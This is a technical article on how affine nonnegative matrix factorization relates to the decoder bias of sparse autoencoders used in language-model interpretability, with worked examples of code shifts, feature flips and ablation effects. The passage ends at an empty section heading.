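# Affine nonnegative factorization and the learned origin of sparse autoencoder codes

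## Nonnegative codes, offsets and the bias terms of a sparse autoencoder

Affine nonnegative matrix factorization describes each vector in a dataset as a shared offset vector plus nonnegative amounts of a limited set of directions. Two signal-processing researchers proposed it in 2007. The same arithmetic is used in the sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that interpretability researchers train on a language model's internal activations to split them into readable pieces. Both methods learn the offset along with their other parameters, and the offset determines what a zero amount means.

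A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each layer it computes a list of numbers for each token, called an activation vector. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) studied vectors of 512 numbers from a small one-layer model at Anthropic. The individual numbers, called neurons, are hard to interpret. For example, one neuron in that model responded to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers therefore look for directions in the space of activation vectors instead. A dictionary is a matrix W whose columns are such directions, and a code is the list of coefficients for how much of each direction a given vector contains. If one column stood for Korean text and another for citations, a token's code would have a separate coefficient for each.

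### Three factorizations

Put n data vectors side by side as the columns of a matrix X. Let W hold k directions and let H hold the n codes, one per column. Nonnegative matrix factorization, NMF for short, looks for

X ≈ WH, with no negative entry in X, W or H.

The directions cannot cancel one another, so they can only add up to form the data. Fu, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Nonnegative Matrix Factorization for Signal and Data Analytics*, ran the method on 13,232 photographs of faces with 49 directions, and the columns of W were pieces of faces.

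Activation vectors usually contain negative numbers, which no sum of nonnegative parts can reproduce. Ding, Li and Jordan (2008), in *Convex and Semi-Nonnegative Matrix Factorizations*, kept the codes nonnegative but let the data and the parts take either sign. They came to this semi-nonnegative factorization from clustering. The k-means algorithm assigns each data point to one cluster centre, which amounts to a code with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. Allowing the code entries to take any nonnegative value gives a semi-nonnegative factorization. Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025), in *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*, chose it for language models because the activations they study often take both signs, and *A Concept-Based Explainability Framework for Large Multimodal Models* (2024) gives the same reason for using it on models that handle both images and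 text. Semi-nonnegative factorization has no offset, so an all-zero code stands for the zero vector.

The remaining constraint rules out very little. In an example with seven data points and two directions, Ding and colleagues report an error of 0.27944, compared with 0.27940 for the singular value decomposition, which gives the smallest error possible with two directions. Gillis and Kumar (2014), in *Exact and Heuristic Algorithms for Semi-Nonnegative Matrix Factorization*, prove more generally that any factorization with k directions and codes of either sign can be converted exactly into a semi-nonnegative one with k + 1 directions. The conversion adds a direction equal to minus the sum of the others. All k + 1 directions then sum to zero, so adding the same number to every code entry of a data point doesn't change its reconstruction, and a large enough number makes every entry nonnegative.

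The affine form adds a constant vector:

X ≈ WH + b1ᵀ.

Here 1 is a column of n ones, so every column of b1ᵀ is the offset b. Laurberg and Hansen introduced this offset term for nonnegative data in *On Affine Non-Negative Matrix Factorization*, arguing that sources with a constant background can leave ordinary NMF with several equally good factorizations. For activations of mixed sign, the natural version keeps H nonnegative and lets W and b have any signs.

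### Identifiability

Without constraints, a factorization WH is ambiguous. For any invertible matrix Q, WH = (WQ)(Q⁻¹H), so the new pair fits exactly as well, but its directions are mixtures of the old ones. A factorization is identifiable when the data and the fitting criterion together exclude all of these alternatives except harmless ones, which only reorder the directions or rescale them and their code entries inversely, such as by doubling a direction and halving its entries.

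Identifiability matters for naming each direction, though not for compressing data, because a mixture of two true directions reconstructs the data perfectly well but has no particular meaning. Fu and colleagues illustrate this with five topics extracted from 1,683 news articles. A classic topic model with no known identifiability guarantee scattered the vocabulary of the 1998 White House scandal over several topics. A method built to guarantee identifiability under mild conditions returned five clean topics, including the scandal, a strike at General Motors and a basketball final. Fu and colleagues also point out that the same data-generating process can be identifiable under one criterion and not under another, so identifiability depends on the criterion as well as the data.

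*Convex Efficient Coding* (Dorrell, Latham and Whittington, 2026) states that the data must come from factors of the assumed form, otherwise the algorithm has nothing to recover. Whether language models meet this condition is unsettled. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability methods, reports that sparse autoencoders trained on the same data from different random starting points often share fewer than half of their directions, with the frequent and semantically clear ones the most stable. The survey recommends treating a trained dictionary as one valid approximate decomposition among several. Its formal statement of the problem, h = D\*z\* + ε for an activation h, a true dictionary D\*, a true code z\* and noise ε, has no offset. Adding an offset b creates a further freedom, because raising one direction's code entry by 1 for every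 activation and subtracting that direction from b leaves every reconstruction unchanged.

### What "nonnegative" presupposes

Three winter mornings have temperatures of −10, 0 and 5 degrees Celsius, or 14, 32 and 41 degrees Fahrenheit. The Celsius list contains a negative number and a zero, but the Fahrenheit list contains neither. For the same weather, whether the temperatures are nonnegative and how many of them are zero depend on where the scale places zero.

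Open Measure's *Basic Empirical Operations*, which reproduces the psychologist S. S. Stevens's 1946 account of measurement scales, describes the zero of an interval scale, such as Celsius or Fahrenheit, as "a matter of convention or convenience". Values convert from one such scale to another by x′ = ax + b, which does not preserve ratios when b is nonzero. For example, 10 °C looks like twice 5 °C, but the same temperatures in Fahrenheit are 50 and 41. Ratios of durations are the same in minutes and hours because a duration of zero means no time in any unit.

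The multiplier a in that formula rescales the code, which is identifiable only up to scale anyway. The constant b makes interpretation harder because it changes which code entries are zero, and readers take a zero to mean that the feature is absent. A code entry of 0.3 on a token might indicate a faint trace of Korean text, or it might be the value that every token has.

### The sparse autoencoder

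In the notation of Bricken and colleagues, a sparse autoencoder computes a code f from an activation vector x and then a reconstruction x̂ from the code:

f = ReLU(W_e(x − b_d) + b_e)

x̂ = W_d f + b_d

ReLU leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with zero, so the code is nonnegative by construction. Each entry of f belongs to one latent, which has its own row of W_e, its own entry of b_e and its own column of W_d. For their 512-number vectors they trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 directions, on about 8 billion activation vectors. With more directions than dimensions, many codes fit the same vector, and the method relies on sparsity, meaning few nonzero entries, to choose among them. Training minimises the average over the data of

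‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₁.

The first term is the reconstruction loss. The second is the L1 penalty, which is the sum of the code entries multiplied by a coefficient λ. The columns of W_d must have length one. Otherwise, training could lower the penalty without making the code sparser, by shrinking the code entries and lengthening the columns to match.

| Sparse autoencoder | Affine factorization | Role |
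|---|---|---|
| x | one column of X | the data vector |
| W_d | W | the dictionary, entries of either sign |
| f | one column of H | the nonnegative code |
| b_d, added to the output | b | the offset |
| W_e, b_e and the subtraction of b_d | no counterpart | compute the code from x |

As the last row shows, the two models differ mainly in how they compute codes. A factorization optimizes the codes for the given data, while an autoencoder computes each code with one fixed formula, so it can also encode new data with little computation. The sparse autoencoder's decoder has the same form as a semi-nonnegative factorization with an offset.

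Three biases appear in the equations, and two of them have the same values. The decoder bias is the b_d added to the output. When every latent is zero, x̂ = b_d, so b_d is the code's origin. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024) call it the "centering term" in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*. The decoder bias is optional. The version that *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) applies to MLP layers, the blocks of neurons inside a transformer, has an encoder bias but no decoder bias, so its origin is the zero vector.

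The encoder bias b_e sets the threshold for each latent to fire. Suppose a latent's entry in b_e is −0.5. If its row of W_e gives 0.7 when applied to x − b_d, the latent fires at 0.2; if the row gives 0.4, the latent stays at zero. A latent with a positive entry fires even when x equals b_d, so an activation vector at this learned origin gets an all-zero code only if no entry of b_e is positive.

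When the encoder subtracts b_d from the input, b_d is called the pre-encoder bias. The subtraction doesn't expand what the encoder can compute, because W_e(x − b_d) + b_e equals W_e x + (b_e − W_e b_d). A different encoder bias could have the same effect. But Bricken and colleagues found, on toy problems with a bias in the data, that their autoencoders failed until they added a learned bias at both the input and the output. They say the support for their design choices is intuition and anecdote, not rigorous ablations. Presumably the subtraction helps training find a good solution that was also available without it. Laboratories have set and tied these biases in different ways, which a later section compares.

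The L1 penalty includes neither b_d nor b_e. Suppose some direction is present at strength 3 on every token. If a latent represents it, the penalty is 3λ per token, but b_d can represent it with the same reconstruction and no penalty. The encoder bias b_e still affects the penalty indirectly, since lowering it makes the codes smaller. Sixteen years earlier, Laurberg and Hansen used an objective that likewise penalized the entries of H but not the offset.

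Barez and colleagues note that the L1 autoencoder is now mainly a baseline. One common replacement, the top-k autoencoder, drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest code entries for each input. There is still an incentive to store a constant direction in the bias, because it would otherwise take up one of the k places on every token.

### Activations with and without a zero of their own

Bricken and colleagues collected their activation vectors just after a ReLU in the language model. Every coordinate is therefore zero or positive, and zero means that the neuron is off and passes nothing on. Like durations, these activations have a natural zero, but that zero is defined for individual neurons. A learned direction combines many neurons, and training can still set a different zero point along it.

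Most current work uses activations that have no natural zero. The residual stream is the vector that passes through a transformer, with each layer adding its output to it. It isn't clipped, so its coordinates take both signs and a coordinate of zero has no special meaning. According to Barez and colleagues, the residual stream in the middle layers is the most studied place to train sparse autoencoders. MLP activations in many newer models also lack a natural zero, because smoother functions replace the ReLU and let some negative values through. For all of these sites the origin is a choice, as it is for temperature, and b_d is the origin learned in training.

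### Two kinds of averaging

Mean-centering is one way to choose the origin by hand. It subtracts the dataset's average activation vector from every activation, which puts the origin at the average and shifts the data without changing its shape.

Transformers already contain an operation that subtracts a mean, called LayerNorm, and the two are easy to confuse. LayerNorm takes one activation vector at a time, averages its coordinates into a single number, subtracts that number from each coordinate and divides by their standard deviation. (A learned rescaling and shift follow, which the table below leaves out.) It never looks at a second data point. Take a dataset of two vectors:

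| | First vector | Second vector | Dataset average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (4, 0, 2) | (6, 2, −2) | (5, 1, 0) |
| After mean-centering | (−1, −1, 2) | (1, 1, −2) | (0, 0, 0) |
| After LayerNorm | (1.22, −1.22, 0) | (1.22, 0, −1.22) | (1.22, −0.61, −0.61) |

After LayerNorm, the coordinates of each vector sum to zero, but both vectors still have 1.22 as their first coordinate. LayerNorm can therefore leave a shared offset in its output, and an autoencoder trained on that output would still have the offset to fit.

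Mean-centering subtracts the average activation, which is rarely the point where every feature is absent. A feature with strength 10 on one token in ten and 0 on the other nine has a mean of 1, so centering turns these values into 9 and −1. A nonnegative code that measures from the mean along this feature's direction cannot represent −1. For the code to be zero on those nine tokens, the offset must be one unit below the mean along that direction.

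## A two-feature example of how the offset can move

Suppose that activation vectors have only two coordinates and depend on two features of the text, whether it is in English and whether it contains a citation. The offset is b = (3, 1). English text adds 2 units of the direction d₁ = (1, 0) and makes up 90% of the data points. A citation adds 1 unit of d₂ = (0.6, 0.8) and occurs on 10% of them, independently of the language. Both directions have length one, as the L1 penalty requires. Only four different vectors can occur:

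| Text | Code | Data vector | Share of points |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, no citation | (2, 0) | (5, 1) | 81% |
| English, citation | (2, 1) | (5.6, 1.8) | 9% |
| Not English, no citation | (0, 0) | (3, 1) | 9% |
| Not English, citation | (0, 1) | (3.6, 1.8) | 1% |

A researcher sees only the data vectors and has to work out the offset, the directions and the codes.

### Shifting the code

Take a vector δ with one entry per direction. Subtract δ_k from every entry in row k of H, and add Wδ to the offset to make up for it:

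WH + b1ᵀ = W(H − δ1ᵀ) + (b + Wδ)1ᵀ.

The two sides are equal because W(δ1ᵀ) and (Wδ)1ᵀ are the same matrix. The new codes are nonnegative whenever each δ_k is at most the smallest value in row k of H, so negative values of δ_k are always allowed. For example, with δ = (−1, 0), the offset becomes (2, 1) and the English entry becomes 3 on English text and 1 elsewhere. Both versions fit the data exactly, so the fit alone cannot determine b, however much data there is.

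Laurberg and Hansen give the same identity in their 2007 paper. Adding a constant to a row of the code has the same effect as adding an offset that is a nonnegative combination of the dictionary's directions. The torso in their Swimmer test images is such a constant. For this reason, the theorem of Dorrell and colleagues recovers the true codes only up to an arbitrary offset.

The L1 penalty removes this freedom if W is fixed and has full column rank, meaning that no column is a linear combination of the others. Suppose that (H, b) and (H′, b′) both fit exactly, with codes h_j and h′_j for data point j. Then W(h_j − h′_j) = b′ − b for every j. Because W has full column rank, only one vector δ satisfies Wδ = b′ − b, so the two sets of codes differ by the same shift δ at every data point. Subtracting δ from every code lowers the L1 penalty of each data point by the sum of the entries of δ.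 The exact fit with the smallest penalty therefore makes each δ_k as large as nonnegativity allows, which is the smallest value in row k of H. Every row then has a minimum of zero.

A code is grounded when every entry reaches zero on at least one data point. For a given W, the exact fit with the lowest L1 penalty is grounded, because shifting the offset could lower any entry that stayed above zero on every point. In the example, moving the offset from (2, 1) to (3, 1) reduces the average L1 penalty (without the coefficient λ) from 2.9 to 1.9, and no further shift can lower it.

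The term "well-grounded" comes from research on separating mixed signals. Pehlevan, Mohan and Chklovskii (2017), in *Blind nonnegative source separation using biological neural networks*, restate a theorem by Mark Plumbley about sources that are independent, nonnegative and well-grounded, meaning that each source has a nonzero probability of falling below any positive threshold. The method first transforms the data so that it differs from the sources only by an unknown rotation or reflection. By Plumbley's theorem, a rotation or reflection of the sources keeps every value nonnegative only if it just reorders them. The first step must not subtract the mean, because the centered values would no longer show where zero was.

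A unique factorization requires more than a zero in every row. *Theorems on Positive Data* (Laurberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2008) proves that ordinary NMF also needs, for every ordered pair of code entries, a data point where the first entry is zero and the second is not (or points that come arbitrarily close to this). If we remove the 1% of points that have a citation but are not in English, citations occur only in English text. We can then add two units of d₁ to the citation direction, which becomes (2.6, 0.8) before rescaling. The codes are still nonnegative and grounded, but the second entry now stands for English and a citation together. The L1 penalty for points with a citation even falls, from 3 to 2.72. With all four kinds of point in the data, this change would need a negative entry.

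### Flipping a feature

A grounded code can still have its zero at the wrong end of a feature. Let m be the largest value that a code entry f takes, and let d be its direction. Replace d by −d, f by m − f, and b by b + md. The reconstruction stays the same:

(b + md) + (m − f)(−d) = b + fd.

The new entry is nonnegative, and it is zero wherever the old one was at its maximum. Ordinary NMF rules out this flip because a nonnegative direction becomes negative when reversed. Plumbley's theorem also rules it out because its model has no offset to absorb md. A sparse autoencoder can represent the flipped version because it has an offset and its dictionary entries can have either sign.

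Flipping the English feature moves the origin to (5, 1) and gives the direction (−1, 0). English text now has an entry of 0, and other text has an entry of 2. The non-English point (3, 1), for instance, equals (5, 1) + 2(−1, 0). Flipping either, both or neither of the features gives four exact fits:

| Flipped | Origin | Average L1 cost | Average number of nonzero entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | (3, 1) | 1.8 + 0.1 = 1.9 | 1.0 |
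| English | (5, 1) | 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Citation | (3.6, 1.8) | 1.8 + 0.9 = 2.7 | 1.8 |
| Both | (5.6, 1.8) | 0.2 + 0.9 = 1.1 | 1.0 |

With k independent directions and two-valued features, there are 2^k such origins. A feature that has size m on a fraction p of the data adds pm to the average L1 penalty in its original form and (1 − p)m when flipped. The penalty is therefore lowest when zero represents the more common state of each feature. The same choice minimizes the number of nonzero entries, so training a top-k autoencoder similarly favors flipping features that are active on more than half the data.

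In the example, no other pair of independent unit-length directions gives a cheaper exact fit. Let s(x) be the sum of the code entries for the data vector x. Since (3.6, 1.8) = (3, 1) + (5.6, 1.8) − (5, 1), the same relation holds for the values of s at these points, and the average cost is

0.8 s(5, 1) + 0.1 s(3, 1) + 0.1 s(5.6, 1.8).

With unit-length directions, s(x) is at least the distance from the origin to x. If the origin is at distance t from (5, 1), it is at least 2 − t from (3, 1) and at least 1 − t from (5.6, 1.8). The average of s(x) is then at least 0.8t + 0.1(2 − t) + 0.1(1 − t) = 0.3 + 0.6t, which equals 0.3 only when the origin is at (5, 1). At the true offset, (3, 1), the average is more than six times as large.

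This depends on the feature having only two values. For a feature of varying strength, a flip lowers the L1 penalty only if the average strength is more than half the maximum. If strengths in English text were spread evenly between 0 and 2, the average over all text would be 0.9, and flipping would raise it to 1.1. A feature whose strength has no upper limit can't be flipped exactly. Flips are therefore most likely for features that are present almost everywhere at a similar strength.

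*How to Center Binary Deep Boltzmann Machines* (Melchior, Fischer and Wiskott, 2013) studies restricted Boltzmann machines, an older kind of neural network with the same symmetry. Their visible and hidden units take the values 0 and 1, and replacing a unit h by 1 − h leaves the machine's probabilities unchanged if the weights and biases change to match. A machine with N visible and M hidden units therefore has 2^(N+M) equivalent versions. The paper's rule for recentring the hidden units changes the visible bias from b to b + W(λ′ − λ), where λ and λ′ are the old and new centres. This has the same form as the shift identity. However, training can give different results for equivalent versions. A machine trained on images of handwritten digits performs better than one trained on the same images with every pixel flipped, although either machine could represent both datasets.

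Training a sparse autoencoder may likewise fail to reach the flipped solution. Consider the English feature alone, with the direction starting at (1, 0), and let the offset move a distance e from 3 towards 5. The 10% of points that are not in English then have a squared error of e², while the code on the other 90% shrinks by e. Apart from a constant, the training loss is

0.1e² − 0.9λe,

which is lowest at e = 4.5λ. With λ = 0.1, the offset settles at 3.45, between the two exact solutions. The loss there is about 0.16, compared with 0.02 for the flipped version. Small rotations of the direction raise the loss, though, so gradient-based training can stay where it is. When λ reaches 0.4, the code shrinks to zero on English text as well, so the latent never fires. The offset is then 4.8, which is the mean of the data along this direction.

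### The mean, the geometric median and the cheapest origin

The mean of the example data is (4.86, 1.08). The geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to the data, is (5, 1), because 81% of the points are there. Moving a distance t away from (5, 1) increases the distance to each of those points by t and reduces the distance to each of the other 19% by at most t. Bricken and colleagues start training with b_d at the geometric median of the dataset and then let it change.

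With unit-length directions, the code entries for x must add up to at least the length of x − b. The average L1 penalty is therefore at least the average distance from the data to the origin b, and choosing the geometric median as b minimizes this lower bound. A dictionary with one direction pointing from b to each distinct data vector would reach the bound exactly.

| Candidate origin | Point | Average distance to the data | Lowest L1 cost of an exact code with two directions |
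|---|---|---|---|
| Both features absent | (3, 1) | 1.87 | 1.9 |
| Mean | (4.86, 1.08) | 0.41 | no exact code exists |
| Geometric median | (5, 1) | 0.29 | 0.3 |

The geometric median and the origin with the lowest sparsity penalty coincide here partly because there are so few features. With 100 independent features of equal size and perpendicular directions, each present on 10% of the data, only about one point in 38,000 has none of them, and the geometric median lies close to the mean. But with one latent per feature, the point where every feature is absent still has the lowest penalty of the 2^100 origins we can get by choosing which features to flip.

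The mean cannot be the origin of an exact nonnegative code with linearly independent directions unless the data are constant. Suppose every data vector can be written as x_j = x̄ + Wh_j, where x̄ is the mean and h_j has no negative entry. Averaging over the data gives x̄ = x̄ + Wh̄, where h̄ is the average code, so Wh̄ = 0. Since the directions are independent, h̄ must be zero. Nonnegative numbers average zero only if they are all zero, so every h_j is zero and every x_j equals x̄.

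Gillis and Kumar prove a more general condition for data without an offset. An exact nonnegative code with as many directions as the rank of the data (the number of dimensions the data span) exists only if all nonzero data vectors lie strictly on one side of some plane through zero. Mean-centered data can't meet this condition, because their average is zero.

A learned offset can still move towards the mean when the fit is not exact. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, trained an autoencoder with a single latent on data containing two independent features. The features had size 1 and perpendicular directions in a 50-dimensional space, and were present in 25% and 20% of the data. The data had no offset. The latent learned the more common feature correctly, and the decoder bias became 0.2 times the direction of the other feature. If the bias contributes a constant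 c along that direction, which has no latent, the average squared error there is 0.2(1 − c)² + 0.8c², which is lowest at c = 0.2.

Chanin and colleagues argue that autoencoders trained on language models almost certainly have fewer latents than the models have features. If so, a real decoder bias probably sets the zero point differently along different directions. It may lie near the feature's more common value along directions that have a latent, while it is pulled towards the mean along those that don't.

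### Larger dictionaries

The proof about the mean doesn't apply when the dictionary is overcomplete, with more directions than dimensions, as a sparse autoencoder's usually is. Directions can then cancel out, as in the conversion by Gillis and Kumar, so Wh̄ can be zero without h̄ being zero. In the example, adding one unit vector opposite to d₁ + d₂ gives an exact code with the mean as its origin and an average L1 norm of 0.99. Using four directions, d₁, −d₁, d₂ and −d₂, lowers the average to 0.54. With the mean as the origin, no dictionary of unit-length directions can bring it below 0.41, the average distance from the data to the mean. Two directions with the origin at (5, 1) give an average of 0.3.

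The proof that shifts are the only alternatives also fails for an overcomplete dictionary. With such a dictionary, moving the offset can change the codes of different data points by different amounts, so the origin that minimizes the objective no longer has to put zero at one end of a feature's range.

Suppose a feature's strength is spread evenly between 0 and 2. A single latent that measures from zero has an average entry of 1. Two latents with opposite directions and the origin at 1 have a combined average of 0.5, because one fires when the strength is above 1 and the other when it is below. Both latents are grounded, but they measure from a middling strength of the feature rather than from its absence. For an opposite pair, the L1 penalty is the average distance from the origin along that direction, so it is lowest when the origin is at the feature's median strength.

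Opposite pairs may also be needed for features with two real poles. *AbsTopK* (2025) gives the example of a male–female axis, which a nonnegative code must either split into two directions or represent on only one side. *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) points out that splitting uses two latents per axis and can divide one coherent feature between latents that never fire together. Both papers propose letting a single latent take positive and negative values. AbsTopK does this by keeping the k entries with the largest absolute values.

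With signed codes, flipping a direction only reverses the sign of its entry, so it can't change the L1 penalty. The penalty still depends on the offset, and it is again lowest when each feature is measured from its median. In the example, this puts the origin at (5, 1), where the penalty is 0.3. The sparsity penalty therefore moves the origin away from (3, 1) whether or not the codes are nonnegative.

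### Ablating a flipped latent

A flip matters most when researchers use a latent to test what a model does. In an ablation, they remove the latent's contribution and measure how the model's predictions change. Bricken and colleagues subtract f_i d_i from the activation vector, which sets the latent to zero and leaves the rest of the vector unchanged. If the latent has the direction (1, 0), ablating it on English text turns (5, 1) into (3, 1), which removes the English feature, while ablating it on other text has no effect.

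With the flipped latent, the results are reversed. On English text the latent is already zero, so ablation leaves (5, 1) unchanged. On non-English text it fires at 2, and removing it gives

(3, 1) − 2(−1, 0) = (5, 1).

Ablating the flipped latent adds the English feature to text that is not in English. A researcher who mistook the latent for an English detector with an odd firing pattern would wrongly conclude that English text does not depend on this direction and that removing "English" affects only other languages. Steering has the same problem, because increasing the latent makes the activation less English.

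Mean-ablation replaces the code entry with its average over the data instead of zero, and it gives the same result for both versions:

| Text without a citation | Original latent set to zero | Flipped latent set to zero | Either latent set to its mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, (5, 1) | (3, 1) | (5, 1) | (4.8, 1) |
| Not English, (3, 1) | (5, 1) is never reached; stays (3, 1) | (5, 1) | (4.8, 1) |

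Replacing the original entry with its average of 1.8 gives 3 + 1.8 = 4.8, and replacing the flipped entry with its average of 0.2 gives 5 − 0.2 = 4.8. More generally, replacing an entry f by f′ changes the activation by (f′ − f)d. A shift leaves f′ − f unchanged, and a flip reverses the sign of both f′ − f and d, so the product stays the same. The result therefore doesn't depend on the origin when the replacement value is taken from the data, but it does when the entry is set to zero.

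Researchers who ablate whole components of a model face a similar problem. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) notes that there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral activation for a component, and repeats its main experiments with mean-ablation as a check. It also lists resample ablation, which substitutes the component's activation on a different input, and optimal ablation, which substitutes the constant that gives the model the lowest loss.

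The choice can also change which latents appear to matter at a given token. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) compares ablations of single latents with a probe, a simple classifier that reads only the final token's activations. Among 548 zero-ablation cases with a non-negligible effect, 213 involved latents that never fired at the final token, so the probe implied no change there. Mean-ablation produced no such cases, because it changes the final token's activations even when the latent is silent there.

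Mean-ablation can produce activations that never occur in the data. In the example, no text has a first coordinate of 4.8, so the rest of the model would process an input unlike any it normally receives. Taking the replacement entry from another data point avoids this here, because English text without a citation would become either (5, 1) or (3, 1), whichever way round the latent was learned.

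## Affine nonnegative matrix factorization on synthetic data and images

The two-feature example had few enough directions to compare the exact fits by hand. In practice, an algorithm has to find the offset and the directions together from arbitrary starting values. Laurberg and Hansen's 2007 paper gives such an algorithm and tests it on two kinds of simulated data, as well as on a set of stick figures and a set of photographs. Their model requires the code, the dictionary and the offset to be nonnegative. A sparse autoencoder requires this only of the code, and the other two constraints affect the results on the stick figures.

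### The cost and the updates

Laurberg and Hansen write the offset as W₀ because it acts like an additional dictionary column. With every column of W scaled to length one, they minimize

½‖X − WH − W₀1ᵀ‖² + λ · (sum of all entries of H).

Without W₀, this is Eggert and Körner's earlier objective for sparse NMF. The offset is neither scaled to length one nor penalized, so its size is as unrestricted as that of a sparse autoencoder's decoder bias.

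Let R = WH + W₀1ᵀ be the current reconstruction. The algorithm repeats three updates, in which ⊗ and the division work entry by entry:

H ← H ⊗ (WᵀX) / (WᵀR + λ)

w_d ← w_d ⊗ [Σ_j h_dj (x_j + (r_jᵀw_d) w_d)] / [Σ_j h_dj (r_j + (x_jᵀw_d) w_d)]

W₀ ← W₀ ⊗ (X1) / (R1)

Here w_d is column d of W, h_dj is its code entry for data point j, and x_j and r_j are the columns of X and R for that point.

The fractions come from the derivatives of the cost. For H, the derivative is WᵀR + λ − WᵀX. The update puts the positive terms in the denominator and the negative term in the numerator, so a code entry grows if its derivative is negative, shrinks if it is positive, and stays the same if it is zero. The update for w_d has extra terms because each column's length is fixed, so only the part of the derivative that changes the column's direction matters. If the data and the starting values are nonnegative,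 every fraction is too, so no entry can become negative.

The third update multiplies each offset entry by the average of the data in that row, divided by the average of the reconstruction. Suppose that a pixel has an average of 0.8 in the data and 0.5 in the reconstruction, of which 0.2 is offset and 0.3 comes from the dictionary. The ratio is 1.6, so the offset rises to 0.32. If the dictionary's share stayed at 0.3, further updates would bring the offset to 0.5. More generally, every nonzero offset entry settles where

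W₀ = x̄ − Wh̄,

which is the mean of the data minus the average contribution of the dictionary. The decoder bias of a sparse autoencoder satisfies the same equation at a minimum of the training loss, provided that the bias appears only at the output.

### Subtracting the minimum instead

A simpler approach is to subtract the smallest value in each row of X and then run ordinary NMF. Laurberg and Hansen object that this may not recover the true factors when the data are noisy. For example, suppose a pixel has a true offset of 3 and nothing else contributes to it in 1,000 images. If the noise is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.5, the smallest of the 1,000 values is typically about 1.4, and more images would make the estimate worse.

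*Generalized Low Rank Models* (2014) points out that subtracting the mean doesn't work for NMF because it creates negative entries. It fits an offset by adding one column to the model and changing the penalties accordingly. Affine NMF can likewise be described as NMF with an extra column whose code entry is fixed at 1 for every data point and is not penalized.

### Why an extra column is not enough

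To make the comparison fair, Laurberg and Hansen gave their two baselines, standard NMF and sparse NMF, one more column than the affine model, so that all three could produce reconstructions of the same rank. The baselines could also represent the true solution exactly by storing the offset in the extra column and keeping its code entry constant.

The first simulation has 2,000 points in a plane. Each point is the sum of a shared offset and random amounts of two directions, with the amounts drawn from an exponential distribution. Each baseline returned one vector that mixed the offset with a true direction and two vectors very close to the offset, while the affine method came close to the true directions.

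The mixing has a simple explanation. For a direction w with code entry h, and any number c,

W₀ + hw = (1 − ch)W₀ + h(w + cW₀).

If c is positive and small enough, 1 − ch is nonnegative at every data point, so ordinary NMF can add some of the offset to the direction and still fit the data exactly. The affine model excludes this because the coefficient of W₀ must be 1 everywhere. Laurberg and colleagues' theorem on the zeros that a unique NMF needs implies the same. A constant code entry is never zero, so ordinary NMF with a column for the offset is never unique on such data.

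The reconstructions of ordinary NMF fill a cone with its tip at zero, and the affine model moves the tip to W₀. In the planar simulation, the exponentially distributed codes are often close to zero, so many points lie near the true tip, and the edges of the cloud run along the two true directions. A cone from zero that contains the same cloud has edges in other directions.

Donoho and Stodden had already used cones to show, in *When Does Non-Negative Matrix Factorization Give a Correct Decomposition into Parts?*, that strictly positive data never have a unique NMF. If every entry is larger than some positive number, the cone of all nonnegative vectors can shrink slightly towards its middle and still contain the data. An offset that is positive in every coordinate always produces such data.

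### The torso in the Swimmer images

Donoho and Stodden also built the Swimmer images, which became a standard test for NMF. The set contains 256 black-and-white pictures of a stick figure, each 32 by 32 pixels. The figure has an unchanging torso of 12 pixels and four limbs of 6 pixels each. Each limb takes one of four positions, and every combination occurs once. Donoho and Stodden prove that NMF is unique for image collections in which every part has a pixel of its own in each position and all combinations occur. Swimmer fails these conditions only because of the torso. When they ran a published NMF program on the images, it found the 16 limb pictures, but several contained faint copies of the torso.

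The torso causes trouble because each limb is always in exactly one position. If w₁ to w₄ are the four pictures of one limb, their code entries h₁ to h₄ add up to 1 in every image. For the torso t, this gives

t + Σ h_p w_p = Σ h_p (w_p + t).

The torso can therefore be included in all four pictures of one limb without changing any image. It can also be split among the limbs in any proportions, for instance by adding a quarter of its brightness to each of the 16 pictures. Laurberg (2008), in *Non-negative Matrix Factorization*, notes that this is why 16 columns are enough to fit the images exactly, although a good description needs 17.

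The penalty distinguishes these fits. If the figure's pixels have the value 1, a limb picture has length √6. Once its column is scaled to length one, its code entry must be √6 whenever the limb is in that position. Adding the torso makes the column longer before scaling, and so makes the code entry larger. These are the resulting costs, leaving out λ:

| Where the torso is stored | Calculation | L1 norm of the code per image |
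|---|---|---|
| In the offset, free of charge | 4√6 | 9.80 |
| A quarter in every limb picture | 4√6.75 | 10.39 |
| All of it in the pictures of one limb | 3√6 + √18 | 11.59 |
| In a penalized column of its own | 4√6 + √12 | 13.26 |

Sparse NMF has no unpenalized offset, so it can use only the last three arrangements. Of these, spreading the torso over every limb picture has the lowest penalty, and giving the torso its own column, the correct answer, has the highest. In Laurberg and Hansen's experiment, sparse NMF put some of the torso into all its pictures. So did standard NMF, which has no penalty and for which all the fits are therefore equally good. Only the affine method recovered the 17 separate parts.

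With a positive λ, the offset that minimizes the objective contains the torso and a faint copy of every limb. The copies in the offset are not penalized, but each adds a small error to the images where that limb is elsewhere. If the limb pictures are held fixed, the objective is lowest when the offset contains each of them at a strength of about 0.14λ.

The result also depends on the dictionary being nonnegative. Suppose that its entries could have either sign, as in a sparse autoencoder, and that we put a quarter of all 16 limb pictures into the offset along with the torso. The column for a limb position then has ¾ at its own pixels and −¼ at the pixels of the other three positions. Its length is √4.5, or 2.12, so the code has an L1 norm of 8.49 per image, lower than any value in the table. Every limb position occurs in a quarter of the images, so this offset is exactly the mean image. (The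 mean can be an exact origin here because the four columns for each limb sum to zero and so aren't independent.)

For a signed dictionary, then, the penalty is lower for a blurred average figure than for the torso. A limit on the number of active entries wouldn't prevent this, since both versions use four per image. The Swimmer result is good evidence for affine NMF, but it doesn't carry over to sparse autoencoders.

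### Offsets in the codes

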